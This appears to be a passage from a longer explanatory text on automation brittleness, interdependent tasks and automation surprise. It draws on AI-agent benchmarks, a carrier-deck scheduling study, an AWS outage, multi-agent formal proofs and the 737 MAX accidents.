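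The gap between 79.4% and 55.0% fits the idea that change makes tasks harder for agents, but the categories contain different tasks, so other differences may contribute. On timed tasks, no model that Yang and colleagues tested reached 6%, and the much older GPT-4o, which completed only 7.4% of the tasks overall, did slightly better than GPT-5.5. Since such a weak model kept up with the leader, the timed tasks may measure response speed, or some feature of the set-up, more than judgement. If speed is the reason, the result illustrates Cummings and Bruni's advice that a quick, good-enough answer can be worth more than a careful one.

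Agents do much better when the rules are clear. Yang and colleagues also used CostBench, in which an agent plans travel with tools that each have a price. During the task, prices change, tools stop working or the user's preferences shift. This is close to what a classical optimizer does when conditions change, and GPT-5.5 replanned well enough to complete 95% of the tasks at the lowest possible cost.

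The most informative results come from ToolMaze, a benchmark that measures how often agents succeed with and without deliberate faults in their tools. Some faults produce an error message, while silent faults make the tool return wrong data without one. The last column of the table is the robustness score that Rabanser and colleagues use.

| Condition | Tasks GPT-5.5 completed | Share of fault-free success |
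|---|---|---|
| No fault | 70.0% | 1.00 |
| Temporary fault with an error message | 67.3% | 0.96 |
| Permanent fault with an error message | 26.8% | 0.38 |
| Temporary silent fault | 16.8% | 0.24 |
| Permanent silent fault | 14.0% | 0.20 |

The drop at the bottom is as steep as that of the invented System A outside its envelope. Some of it may reflect harder tasks rather than brittleness. When a tool fails permanently, the agent has to find another way to do the job, and a person would probably also succeed less often. Task difficulty is a weaker explanation for the temporary silent faults, which go away if the agent asks again. Temporary faults with an error message go away in the same way, and GPT-5.5 got past nearly all of them. The model appears to seldom repeat or double-check a request when nothing indicates that the answer is wrong.

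GPT-5.5 coped well with changes that were clearly signalled and badly with those it had to discover for itself. This pattern is more informative than the scores, since OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which probably score higher on all of these tests. With a system like this, the concern is now less that designers failed to list a variable and more that the agent failed to check available information. The sketching pilots who never opened the wind display made much the same mistake.

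Training on changing tasks helps, at least for small models. Yang and colleagues wrote software that adds events to ordinary tasks, such as another customer booking the hotel room just after the agent has confirmed that it is free. They trained small models on 2,095 successful runs by a larger model. The smallest model went from completing 3% of the CostBench tasks to 70%, although none of the training tasks came from CostBench or the other two benchmarks.

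The models' learning depended heavily on which kinds of change their training included. Yang and colleagues trained one model on equally large sets of examples that each left out one kind. When trained on all kinds, it completed 87% of the CostBench tasks, but only 50% without examples in which the user's request changed. With a set half the size that included every kind, it completed 81%. The sets also differed in other ways, such as which tasks they covered, so the missing kind of change may not account for the whole difference.

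Silent faults remained difficult after training. The largest of the small models improved from 7.5% to 14.8% on temporary ones but only from 10.0% to 10.3% on permanent ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that their training scenarios may not have included changes of this type. If they are right, the people who wrote the scenario generator left out something that turned out to matter, which is the problem Cummings and Bruni described for the designers of optimizers.

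## Interdependent subtasks: how one error reaches the rest

An error in one part of a task may stay there or ruin the rest, depending on how the parts connect. A clerk who mistypes one address on a mailing list loses one letter, but a surveyor who gets the first measurement of a building wrong may put every wall in the wrong place. Wood called this difficulty coordinative complexity. Writers who cite Cummings and Bruni's claim apply it to this difficulty as well as to changing conditions.

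### Kinds of interdependence

The jobs on the deck of an aircraft carrier depend on one another in at least four ways:

- They share resources. Two aircraft can't use one catapult at the same time, so every assignment limits the others.
- Some have a required order. The crew must fuel and arm an aircraft before it taxis to a catapult.
- Some depend on timing. Neighboring catapults can't launch at the same moment, and an aircraft with a fuel leak has to land before its fuel runs out.
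- They rely on shared information. If the tower changes the landing order but the deck crew still has the old one, both can do their jobs properly and still cause an accident.

Because of these links, planners can't always divide a task into parts and solve each part separately. Suppose a commander wants two drones in the air immediately, just as an aircraft with a fuel leak approaches. Someone planning only the launches might choose catapults 3 and 4, while someone planning only the landings would bring the leaking aircraft in at once. Each choice is sensible on its own, but launches from those two catapults interfere with the landing strip. One plan has to change, and neither planner has enough information to decide which.

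One solution is to have a single planner solve both problems together. Another is a rule that keeps the two jobs apart, such as launching only from the forward catapults while aircraft are landing. This leaves two potentially useful catapults idle but lets the launch and landing teams work separately. Dividing up a task works well when such a rule exists and has few drawbacks.

### Perrow's theory of accidents

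The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of how such links cause disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by how tightly their parts are coupled and how those parts interact.

In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack between the parts that a fault in one quickly reaches the others. People can't delay a step or change the order, and there is often only one way to get the result. Designers have to build in any spare capacity beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute when something goes wrong.

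Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't see or understand right away. Perrow contrasted this with linear interactions, like those on an assembly line, where everyone can see which station has stopped and what will happen next. He considered a dam tightly coupled but mostly linear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely causes immediate harm in another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

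Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, since each one adds parts that can interact in new ways. Such systems are also hard to manage, because tight coupling favors central control and fixed, rapid responses, while complexity favors letting people on the spot investigate and improvise.

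The theory's main weakness is that neither tight coupling nor complexity has an agreed measure, so an analyst who already knows about an accident can easily find both in the system that had it. The theory is more useful for deciding where to look for problems than for predicting how often they will occur.

### How errors add up

Suppose that a task has 20 subtasks, that an automated system does each one correctly 98% of the time, and that the result is good only if every subtask is correct. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the probability of a good result is

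0.98²⁰ ≈ 66.8%

Now suppose a check after each subtask catches 80% of errors and someone repairs them. The error rate per subtask falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the probability of a good result rises to 0.996²⁰, or about 92.3%.

| Number of subtasks | All correct, without checks | All correct, with 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 67.0% |

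With these checks, a task can be about five times as long and still be as likely to succeed.

The table gives only the chance that every subtask is correct. How much damage one error does depends on how the subtasks are linked. If the 20 subtasks are separate, like the addresses on a mailing list, an average of 19.6 will be correct. If each one builds on the result before it, like the surveyor's measurements, an error in the third subtask makes the remaining 17 useless, and the average number of correct results falls to about 16.3.

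In practice, errors often share a cause, so they aren't independent. If one job in ten arrives with bad data, the error rate per subtask might be 11% on those jobs and 1% on the rest. The average is still 2%, but the share of jobs with no errors rises to 74.6% because the errors are concentrated in fewer jobs. Fewer than 10% of the jobs with bad data come out right. Correlation can therefore raise the overall success rate and still leave an operator with a day when nearly every job fails.

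Correlated errors do more harm when the person or program checking the work tends to make the same mistakes as the one doing it. Suppose half of all errors come from a misunderstanding that the worker and the checker share. If the checker catches none of those and 80% of the rest, it catches only 40% overall, and the probability of a good result on 20 subtasks drops from 92.3% to about 78.5%. Two copies of the same language model may well share misunderstandings, so a measurement or a test that works differently is usually a better check than a second copy.

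### The carrier-deck experiment

Navy officers have traditionally planned carrier operations at a metal table they call the Ouija board. According to MIT News, they move small aircraft-shaped cutouts around a diagram of the deck and use colored pins to mark which ones need fuel or maintenance. When a catapult breaks, someone has to rearrange the whole plan on the spot. In *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (Ryan, Banerjee et al., 2014), Cummings and her colleagues tested whether an optimization algorithm would do this better than the officers' rules of thumb.

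An integer linear program is an optimization problem in which the choices are whole numbers, in this case yes or no. The program had to choose when each aircraft would start each of its tasks, so as to make this total as small as possible:

sum over all *i*, *j* and *k* of *p*ᵢ × (*t*ᵢⱼ + *k*Δ*t*) × *y*ᵢⱼₖ

Here *y*ᵢⱼₖ is 1 if aircraft *i* starts task *j* at time step *k*, and 0 otherwise. Each time step lasts Δ*t*, so the task starts at *k*Δ*t*. Adding the expected duration *t*ᵢⱼ gives the finishing time. The priority *p*ᵢ runs from 1 to 5. Each aircraft began at 3 and moved up to 5 if it developed a fuel or hydraulic leak, so delays to a leaking aircraft counted for more.

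The interdependence came in through constraints. For tasks with a required order, the program used

*S*ₙ ≥ *S*ₘ + *d*ₘₙ

which means that task *n* can't start until at least a time *d*ₘₙ after task *m* has started. Other constraints kept the program from assigning more aircraft to a catapult than it could handle, from scheduling unsafe pairs of launches and landings together, and from leaving a leaking aircraft in the air past its deadline. The search for a plan took no more than half a second. The resulting plans were within about 2% of the best possible total, while a standard solver that looked for the exact optimum needed more than three seconds in the hardest scenario.

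To find out how people do the job, Ryan and colleagues consulted more than two dozen experienced naval personnel. The Navy had no written rules for replanning, but the answers were fairly consistent, and the group condensed them into nine heuristics:

1. Change the schedule as little as possible.
2. Save time, but not at the expense of safety.
3. Stop operations if anyone is in immediate danger.
4. Spread the work evenly across the deck.
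5. Keep as many catapults and other resources available as possible.
6. Keep traffic orderly by directing it toward the interior of the deck.
7. Put returning aircraft in a suitable landing order.
8. Plan where each aircraft will park after it lands.
9. Deal with true emergencies in the air at once, but let less serious faults wait if fixing them would disrupt the deck.

Several of these rules make jobs less dependent on each other. With spare catapults, the crew can redirect aircraft when one breaks, and with few changes to the schedule, they have fewer people to inform.

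The experiment took place in a computer simulation. A single operator watched for a failure and then replanned, either by applying the heuristics by hand or by using the optimizer. Because the simulated jobs varied randomly in length, Ryan and colleagues ran each scenario 30 times with each method and 30 times with no replanning, as a baseline.

| Scenario | Total time, heuristics | Total time, optimizer | Leaking aircraft moved forward, heuristics | Leaking aircraft moved forward, optimizer |
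|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: a catapult fails while 20 aircraft launch | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Moderate: 20 aircraft land, one with a fuel leak and one with a hydraulic fault | 55.5 min | 54.4 min | 11 places | 1 place |
| Complex: 18 aircraft land, one with a fuel leak, while two drones launch | 45.9 min | 47.2 min | To the front | 1 place |

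In the simple scenario, both methods divided the waiting aircraft evenly between the two working catapults. The optimizer's plan made each crew member work about a minute longer. The optimizer used average arrival times for crew members instead of their actual positions, because tracking each person would have made the problem too large to solve in time.

The optimizer did better overall in the moderate scenario. It finished a minute sooner and cut the aircraft's combined waiting time from 223 minutes to 209. But the heuristics gave the leaking aircraft a much larger safety margin by moving it 11 places forward. They also moved the aircraft with the hydraulic fault seven places back, while the optimizer moved it back six. That aircraft might crash or get stuck on the landing strip, which could close it for half an hour or more while others ran low on fuel.

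In the complex scenario, the optimizer rearranged almost the entire landing order. Each change slightly delayed the aircraft involved, and the delays added up until they cancelled the benefit of moving the leaking aircraft forward. Ryan and colleagues had not deliberately built these delays into the simulation, so the optimizer did not account for them. The heuristics avoided most of the delays because their first rule was to change as little as possible. With no replanning, the mission also took 45.9 minutes.

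Across the three scenarios, the heuristics did better on 11 of 17 measures and the optimizer on three, with no clear difference on the other three. This count exaggerates the heuristics' advantage, because the measures overlap and most of the differences were small. Running a simulation 30 times can make even a one-minute difference statistically clear. Some measures also favored the cautious approach by design. For example, landing the leaking aircraft sooner counted as better, even though the optimizer's plan also landed it with enough fuel.

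Ryan and colleagues noted that the optimizer's smaller safety margins caused no serious harm and suggested that the deck may have more flexibility than the experts assume. But 30 runs are too few to learn much about rare disasters. If a smaller margin caused an accident once in 1,000 operations, there would be a 97% chance of seeing none in 30.

The simulation is another limitation. The Navy published no detailed data on deck operations, so Ryan and colleagues estimated how long each job took from interviews, videos and visits. They did not formally validate the simulation, though naval staff who reviewed it thought it was accurate. They also tested the experts' rules rather than the experts themselves, who might have broken a rule when the situation called for it. Neither method could speed up an aircraft or clear a blocked catapult, which may be partly why the results were so close.

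The hidden effect of reordering is an example of the kind of link that Cummings and Bruni warned designers leave out. Performance worsened by about a minute and no aircraft crashed, so this was not brittleness as defined earlier. In *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (2011), Ryan, Cummings and colleagues had described planning algorithms as "often brittle" in highly dynamic settings, but their later experiment found a much milder problem.

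### Whether a computer can coordinate better than people

Interdependence may be a reason to use a computer. People usually coordinate by dividing up the work, so each person sees only part of it. A central program can consider every listed constraint at once, as in the airport example. Jason Ryan, who led the carrier study as a PhD student, told MIT News that people are not very good at quickly building a full schedule that allows for failures, while algorithms are exceptionally good at it.

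The moderate scenario supports Ryan, since the optimizer found a landing order that saved 14 minutes of waiting. A central planner has an advantage when designers know the constraints and the computer can process them in time. Faster computers have also made it easier to include details such as the position of each crew member.

The harder problem is getting all the relevant facts into the program. In Ryan's example, a deck handler might move a pilot with a history of shaky landings forward in the landing order to leave time for a second attempt. Ryan thought this kind of knowledge was hard to program, but a language model could take it into account if someone had written it down. The 2014 study suggested adding the experts' heuristics to the optimizer, which would let it use some of what they had learned without anyone working out why each rule helps.

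### A collision between automated processes

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, had a failure that closely fits Perrow's description. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produces new plans for DynamoDB's addresses, and three copies of a program called the Enactor enter the plans into the directory. The copies run independently so the work can continue if one fails.

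On the night of October 19, two of the copies collided:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest one.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had compared the plans only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
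4. The fast Enactor was cleaning up old plans at the same time, and it deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just applied.

This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to step in.

Each step was reasonable if the others went as expected. A single comparison is enough when updates are quick, and deleting old plans is safe when nothing is using them. The collision came from an interaction that nobody had planned for, which is what Perrow meant by complexity. It was possible only because AWS had added the extra Enactors to make the system more resilient.

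Engineers restored the directory in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half. AWS's service for renting virtual servers had used DynamoDB to track its physical machines, and many of those records had expired. When the database came back, so many machines needed new records that attempts to create them timed out, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

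The new servers then started running before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks therefore failed on equipment that was working properly, and the system took that equipment out of service. Engineers restored it by switching off the automatic removal.

AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. GPT-5.5 handled this kind of silent fault badly in ToolMaze.

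Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, so the coupling was not tight everywhere. Much of what AWS promised afterwards would add slack, such as a limit on how much equipment one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. AWS also turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault.

AWS still needs automation to manage the directory, because services like DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of entries, more than people could keep up to date. We also can't tell from one company's account of one failure how often such systems avoid a collision.

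### Teams of AI agents

Teams of language-model agents have some of the same problems. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares them to networks of cooperating computers. In both, the members work at the same time without automatically seeing the overall situation. The paper lists conflicting information, communication overhead and slow members among the difficulties that the teams share with these networks, and AWS's Enactor was a slow member in this sense.

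Controlled comparisons show that adding agents often doesn't help. *PACE* (2026) pooled results from several studies and found that teams of agents outperformed a single agent that could produce several answers in only 24% of 360 comparisons. In one of the studies, teams helped with retrieving financial information, which agents can do in parallel, but hurt performance on software and planning tasks that had to proceed in sequence.

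Teams of agents can look better than they are because they use more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave teams and single agents equal budgets of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces while working out an answer. On questions that required connecting several facts, single agents did at least as well as teams across three families of models. *PACE* reports that teams did better with a budget of only 100 tokens, which cut the single agent's reasoning short, but that single agents led from 500 tokens upward.

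Handoffs are one likely reason, because an agent that receives a summary can't recover what the summary left out. But a single agent's accuracy may fall as the record of its earlier work gets longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this tradeoff mathematically.

To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose a fresh agent makes errors on 0.1% of steps and each handoff adds 0.3 percentage points. A single agent also starts at 0.1%, but its error rate gradually climbs to 1% as its record grows. The single agent is more reliable on a short task, but on a long enough one, using a fresh agent for each step is better because the error rate stays at 0.4%. If the single agent's error rate never rose above 0.3%, a handoff after every step would never be worthwhile, though less frequent handoffs still might be.

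### What dozens of agents proved in 2026

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The proof took 11 days and used about 29,500 intermediate theorems, many of which relied on others. If the agents had got each theorem right 98% of the time, with independent errors and no checks, their chance of getting them all right would have been about 1 in 10²⁵⁹.

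Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem with agents failed. According to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which.

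Prove2Me also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can therefore build on a statement before anyone has proved it, and another agent can rewrite the proof without disrupting other work, as long as the statement stays the same. Like the rule about forward catapults, this separation lets teams work on connected parts without constantly consulting one another.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

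They also needed separate computing resources. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the team of 1,000, Anthropic gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

Axiom Math, an AI company, took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a checked version with 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, so they proved that part a different way.

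### How far a proof checker helps

Lean made these projects possible because it stops an incorrect proof from reaching the theorems that rely on it. It checks each proof by fixed logical rules, so the misunderstandings of the agent that wrote the proof don't affect the check. In the earlier arithmetic, this means catching nearly 100% of errors in the proofs, so the length of the task has little effect on whether the result is right. An error still wastes an agent's time and computing, but it doesn't spoil other agents' work.

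Mathematics is also loosely coupled in Perrow's sense, even though its theorems depend heavily on one another. An agent can fail a hundred times and try again, and the theorem stays the same. A deck crew has no exact test of whether a plan is right, and it can't undo a crash. The success of the proof projects is therefore good evidence that agents can handle a very large number of dependencies, but weak evidence that they could run a flight deck.

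Even in mathematics, where Lean can test whether a proof matches its statement, it can't identify a false statement before agents build on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually reviewed each statement before work began, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer missed a false statement because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to use the statement in a proof.

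Prove2Me had tested each proof separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were correct, so the proofs also had to be checked together. After the last proof was finished, the team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project and ran two outside checking tools on it.

This caution was justified, because checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical short proof of the same theorem. The bug was outside Lean's core, and the false proof relied on an extra assumption that Lean would list on request. Anthropic's final build, which allowed only Lean's three standard assumptions, would have rejected the proof.

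Keeping the pieces separate in the Fermat project led to duplication. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and about a fifth of all lines were copies. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later, more integrated work, a single library of 16 million lines that other projects can reuse. Sharing avoids much of the duplication, but a change to a shared definition can affect everything that uses it.

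The copies did not protect the Fermat proof from changes in Lean itself, on which every file depended. When Anthropic moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and updated the standard mathematics library to match, 26% of the proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair.

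## Automation surprise: when the system and its operator disagree about what it is doing

AWS's slow Enactor caused damage because it acted on an out-of-date comparison. An operator's understanding of an automated system can also go out of date, and then even a system that works as designed can cause an accident. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

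The concept comes from aviation. Nadine Sarter and David Woods were already using the term in 1993, and the usual definition comes from *Automation Surprises*, a 1997 handbook chapter they wrote with Charles Billings. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, explain that a surprise starts as a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is actually set to do. The risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

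- The automation acts without an immediate instruction from a person.
- Its users misunderstand how it works in some situations.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

In her work on driverless cars, Cummings calls this kind of problem "mode confusion". In *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications*, Cummings and Ryan (2013) use the term for cases where an operator makes decisions while mistaken about what state the system is in. They took the idea from earlier safety research and most of their examples from aviation. They add a link to boredom, because people with little to do get distracted and lose track of the machine. They also note that ordinary drivers, unlike airline pilots, get little or no formal training. Sarter and Woods put more weight on complicated rules and poor displays, which can mislead even a pilot who is paying full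 attention.

### How a surprise develops

A mode is a setting that determines which set of rules an automated system follows, and so how it responds. An airliner's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, has many modes, including at least five for changing altitude. It also changes modes without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or is about to fly too slowly.

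Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how an unintended mode change contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990:

1. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had set earlier, so the autopilot had started to level off. The pilot apparently did not realize this.
2. The pilot set a lower altitude. Normally this would not have been enough to change the mode, but during the leveling-off phase it switched the aircraft to a mode called Open Descent.
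3. The cockpit displayed the new mode, but a pilot who expects no change has little reason to look for one.
4. In Open Descent the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. The crew found out what had happened only 10 seconds before impact.
5. With the engines at idle, they could not recover in time.

Sarter and Woods inferred what the pilot was thinking from what the aircraft did, so the explanation of why the pilot missed the change is less certain than the fact that the change occurred.

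Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom notice a misunderstanding from the displays. They usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they have less time to correct the problem.

### One setting, two descents

On one type of airliner that Sarter and Woods discuss, pilots used the same display to enter either a descent angle or a vertical speed. The active mode determined whether the entry set the angle or the speed, and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same on the display as a speed of 2,500 feet per minute.

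Suppose that a pilot wants a descent of 2.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, chosen here for illustration, the aircraft covers about 14,180 feet of ground per minute, so its vertical speed in feet per minute should be

14,180 × tan 2.5° ≈ 620

If the system is in vertical-speed mode, the aircraft descends at 2,500 feet per minute instead, about four times as fast. From a height of 2,500 feet, the pilot expects to have four minutes before reaching the ground but has only one.

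This is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the system is in. Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. Sarter and Woods argue that systems such as autopilots widen the problem because they keep acting on their own. A pilot can also make a mode error by doing nothing when the aircraft is in a mode that requires someone to step in.

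### What pilots knew about their autopilots

A survey by Earl Wiener found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still sometimes surprised by its automation. Sarter and Woods wanted to know what those surprises were. They studied Boeing 737-300 pilots in three ways, starting with a survey that went to 887 pilots at one airline and drew 135 replies.

Pilots sent in 54 reports of trouble entering data, largely because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 reports concerned how the computer calculated descents, and 28 concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. In one case, air-traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew did not change the planned cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending,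 and its speed dropped from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out why. When they did start the descent, the computer compensated for the delay by commanding a rate of 6,000 feet per minute, which set off an alert at air-traffic control.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and the survey was specifically about surprises, so it is good evidence of what goes wrong but not of how often. Sarter also watched ten crews train for the aircraft. They learned the basic operations quickly, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how the modes worked together.

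For the main experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around the problems found in the earlier studies. They gave the pilots some tasks to carry out and asked them how they would handle others.

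Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse on unusual situations and on predicting what the system would do:

| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 immediately included disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 named both |
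| Say at what altitude the go-around mode becomes available in a landing | 5 knew |
| Leave the automatic approach mode late in the approach | 3 knew all three methods, and 7 knew none |

The aborted takeoff is another case in which one action has two effects, here depending on the aircraft's speed. The autothrottle controls engine power. Once the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the pilot can pull the throttle levers back and they will stay there. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting it, and one of the four who included it did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

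The pilots described this procedure but did not carry it out. In a real takeoff, some might have felt the levers move and held them back, as two pilots said they would. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would react in time.

During the approach, the experimenters switched off the simulated radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of this on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display.

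Many of the pilots had not known about these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flights had seldom exposed the gaps, because pilots can get by with a few familiar modes.

### How common surprises are

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. The typical pilot in the survey flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or altitude. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

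De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to test two explanations. One is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other, which they favored, is that pilots are trying to make sense of a complex system they only partly understand. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not reduced their trust in the automation at all. Among those who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves.

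Neither result settles the question. Pilots in the survey had to recall a time when they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favors surprises they noticed themselves and excludes any that nobody noticed. De Boer and Dekker also report that too much trust made up only 12% of the causes pilots gave, but pilots could name several causes. The 38 who named too much trust were 21% of those who described a surprise.

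The most common answer, given in 63% of cases, was that the system had malfunctioned. De Boer and Dekker took this to mean that the pilots had misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems seldom fail. That is plausible, but they did not check the individual events, and some of the systems may really have failed.

### Surprise, malfunction, brittleness and automation bias

A pilot who sees an aircraft turn the wrong way may not be able to tell whether something has broken. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, stresses that automation can perform as designed and still endanger a flight. Surprise also differs from brittleness and from automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even against contradictory evidence. Each of the four can occur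 without the others:

| Problem | Example in which it occurs alone |
|---|---|
| Surprise | A pilot enters a new approach while already on the approach, and the aircraft starts to turn back to the beginning. The pilot is startled for a moment, then sees that the system has correctly followed the new entry. |
| Malfunction | Mechanics tell a crew before departure that the autopilot is broken. It does not engage, as the crew expected, and they fly by hand. |
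| Brittleness | A dispatcher knows that a route planner treats forecasts as certain. On a stormy day it proposes a dangerous route, as the dispatcher expected, and the dispatcher rejects it. |
| Automation bias | A spelling checker makes one of its usual mistakes with a surname. The editor accepts the change even though the correct spelling is on the letter in front of them. |

The first example comes from the Dutch survey, and the others are invented.

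Brittleness often leads to surprise. People learn what to expect from a system by watching it in ordinary conditions, so their expectations are least reliable at the edge of its operating envelope. If the system does not signal that it has reached that edge, its operator still expects normal performance. The dispatcher in the table avoids a surprise only by knowing the planner's weakness beforehand.

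A safeguard against brittleness can also cause surprise. If a 737-300 pilot commands too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode, the aircraft loses speed. The system then switches to another mode to keep the speed safe, and the rate of climb may change sharply. Pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey mentioned this uncommanded mode change more often than any other. In the simulator study, all six pilots in training and five of the 14 experienced pilots were unable to say what would happen in such a climb. Designers who add automatic protection therefore also need to make clear when it takes over.

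### The 737 MAX accidents

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both involved MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that Boeing added to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737 model. When a sensor showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

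Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, treat the accidents as examples of a general danger, automation that acts on a mistaken model of the world. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about such "literal-minded" machines in 1950. The three words of the title fit MCAS closely:

- It was wrong because it relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down although the nose was not too high.
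- It was strong because it could move the stabilizer faster than the pilots could with their electric switches. It could also start again five seconds after it stopped.
- It was silent because nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was acting. Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manuals, and the Lion Air crew did not know that it existed.

The effect of pulling back on the control column also depended on which system was active. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that if the autopilot wrongly moves the stabilizer to push the nose down, the pilot can stop it by pulling back, because a switch under the cockpit floor cuts off the motor. Boeing disabled this switch while MCAS was active, since MCAS was meant to work even as the pilot pulled back. A pilot who saw the nose going down could not tell which system was responsible, and so could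 not predict whether pulling back would help. The aircraft's behavior would have looked random to the pilot, even though its designers could predict it fully.

On the Lion Air flight, the confusion began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft lifted off, the false sensor reading made the captain's control column shake, which warns that the wings are about to lose lift. Other alerts indicated that the left and right instruments were showing different speeds and altitudes. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it.

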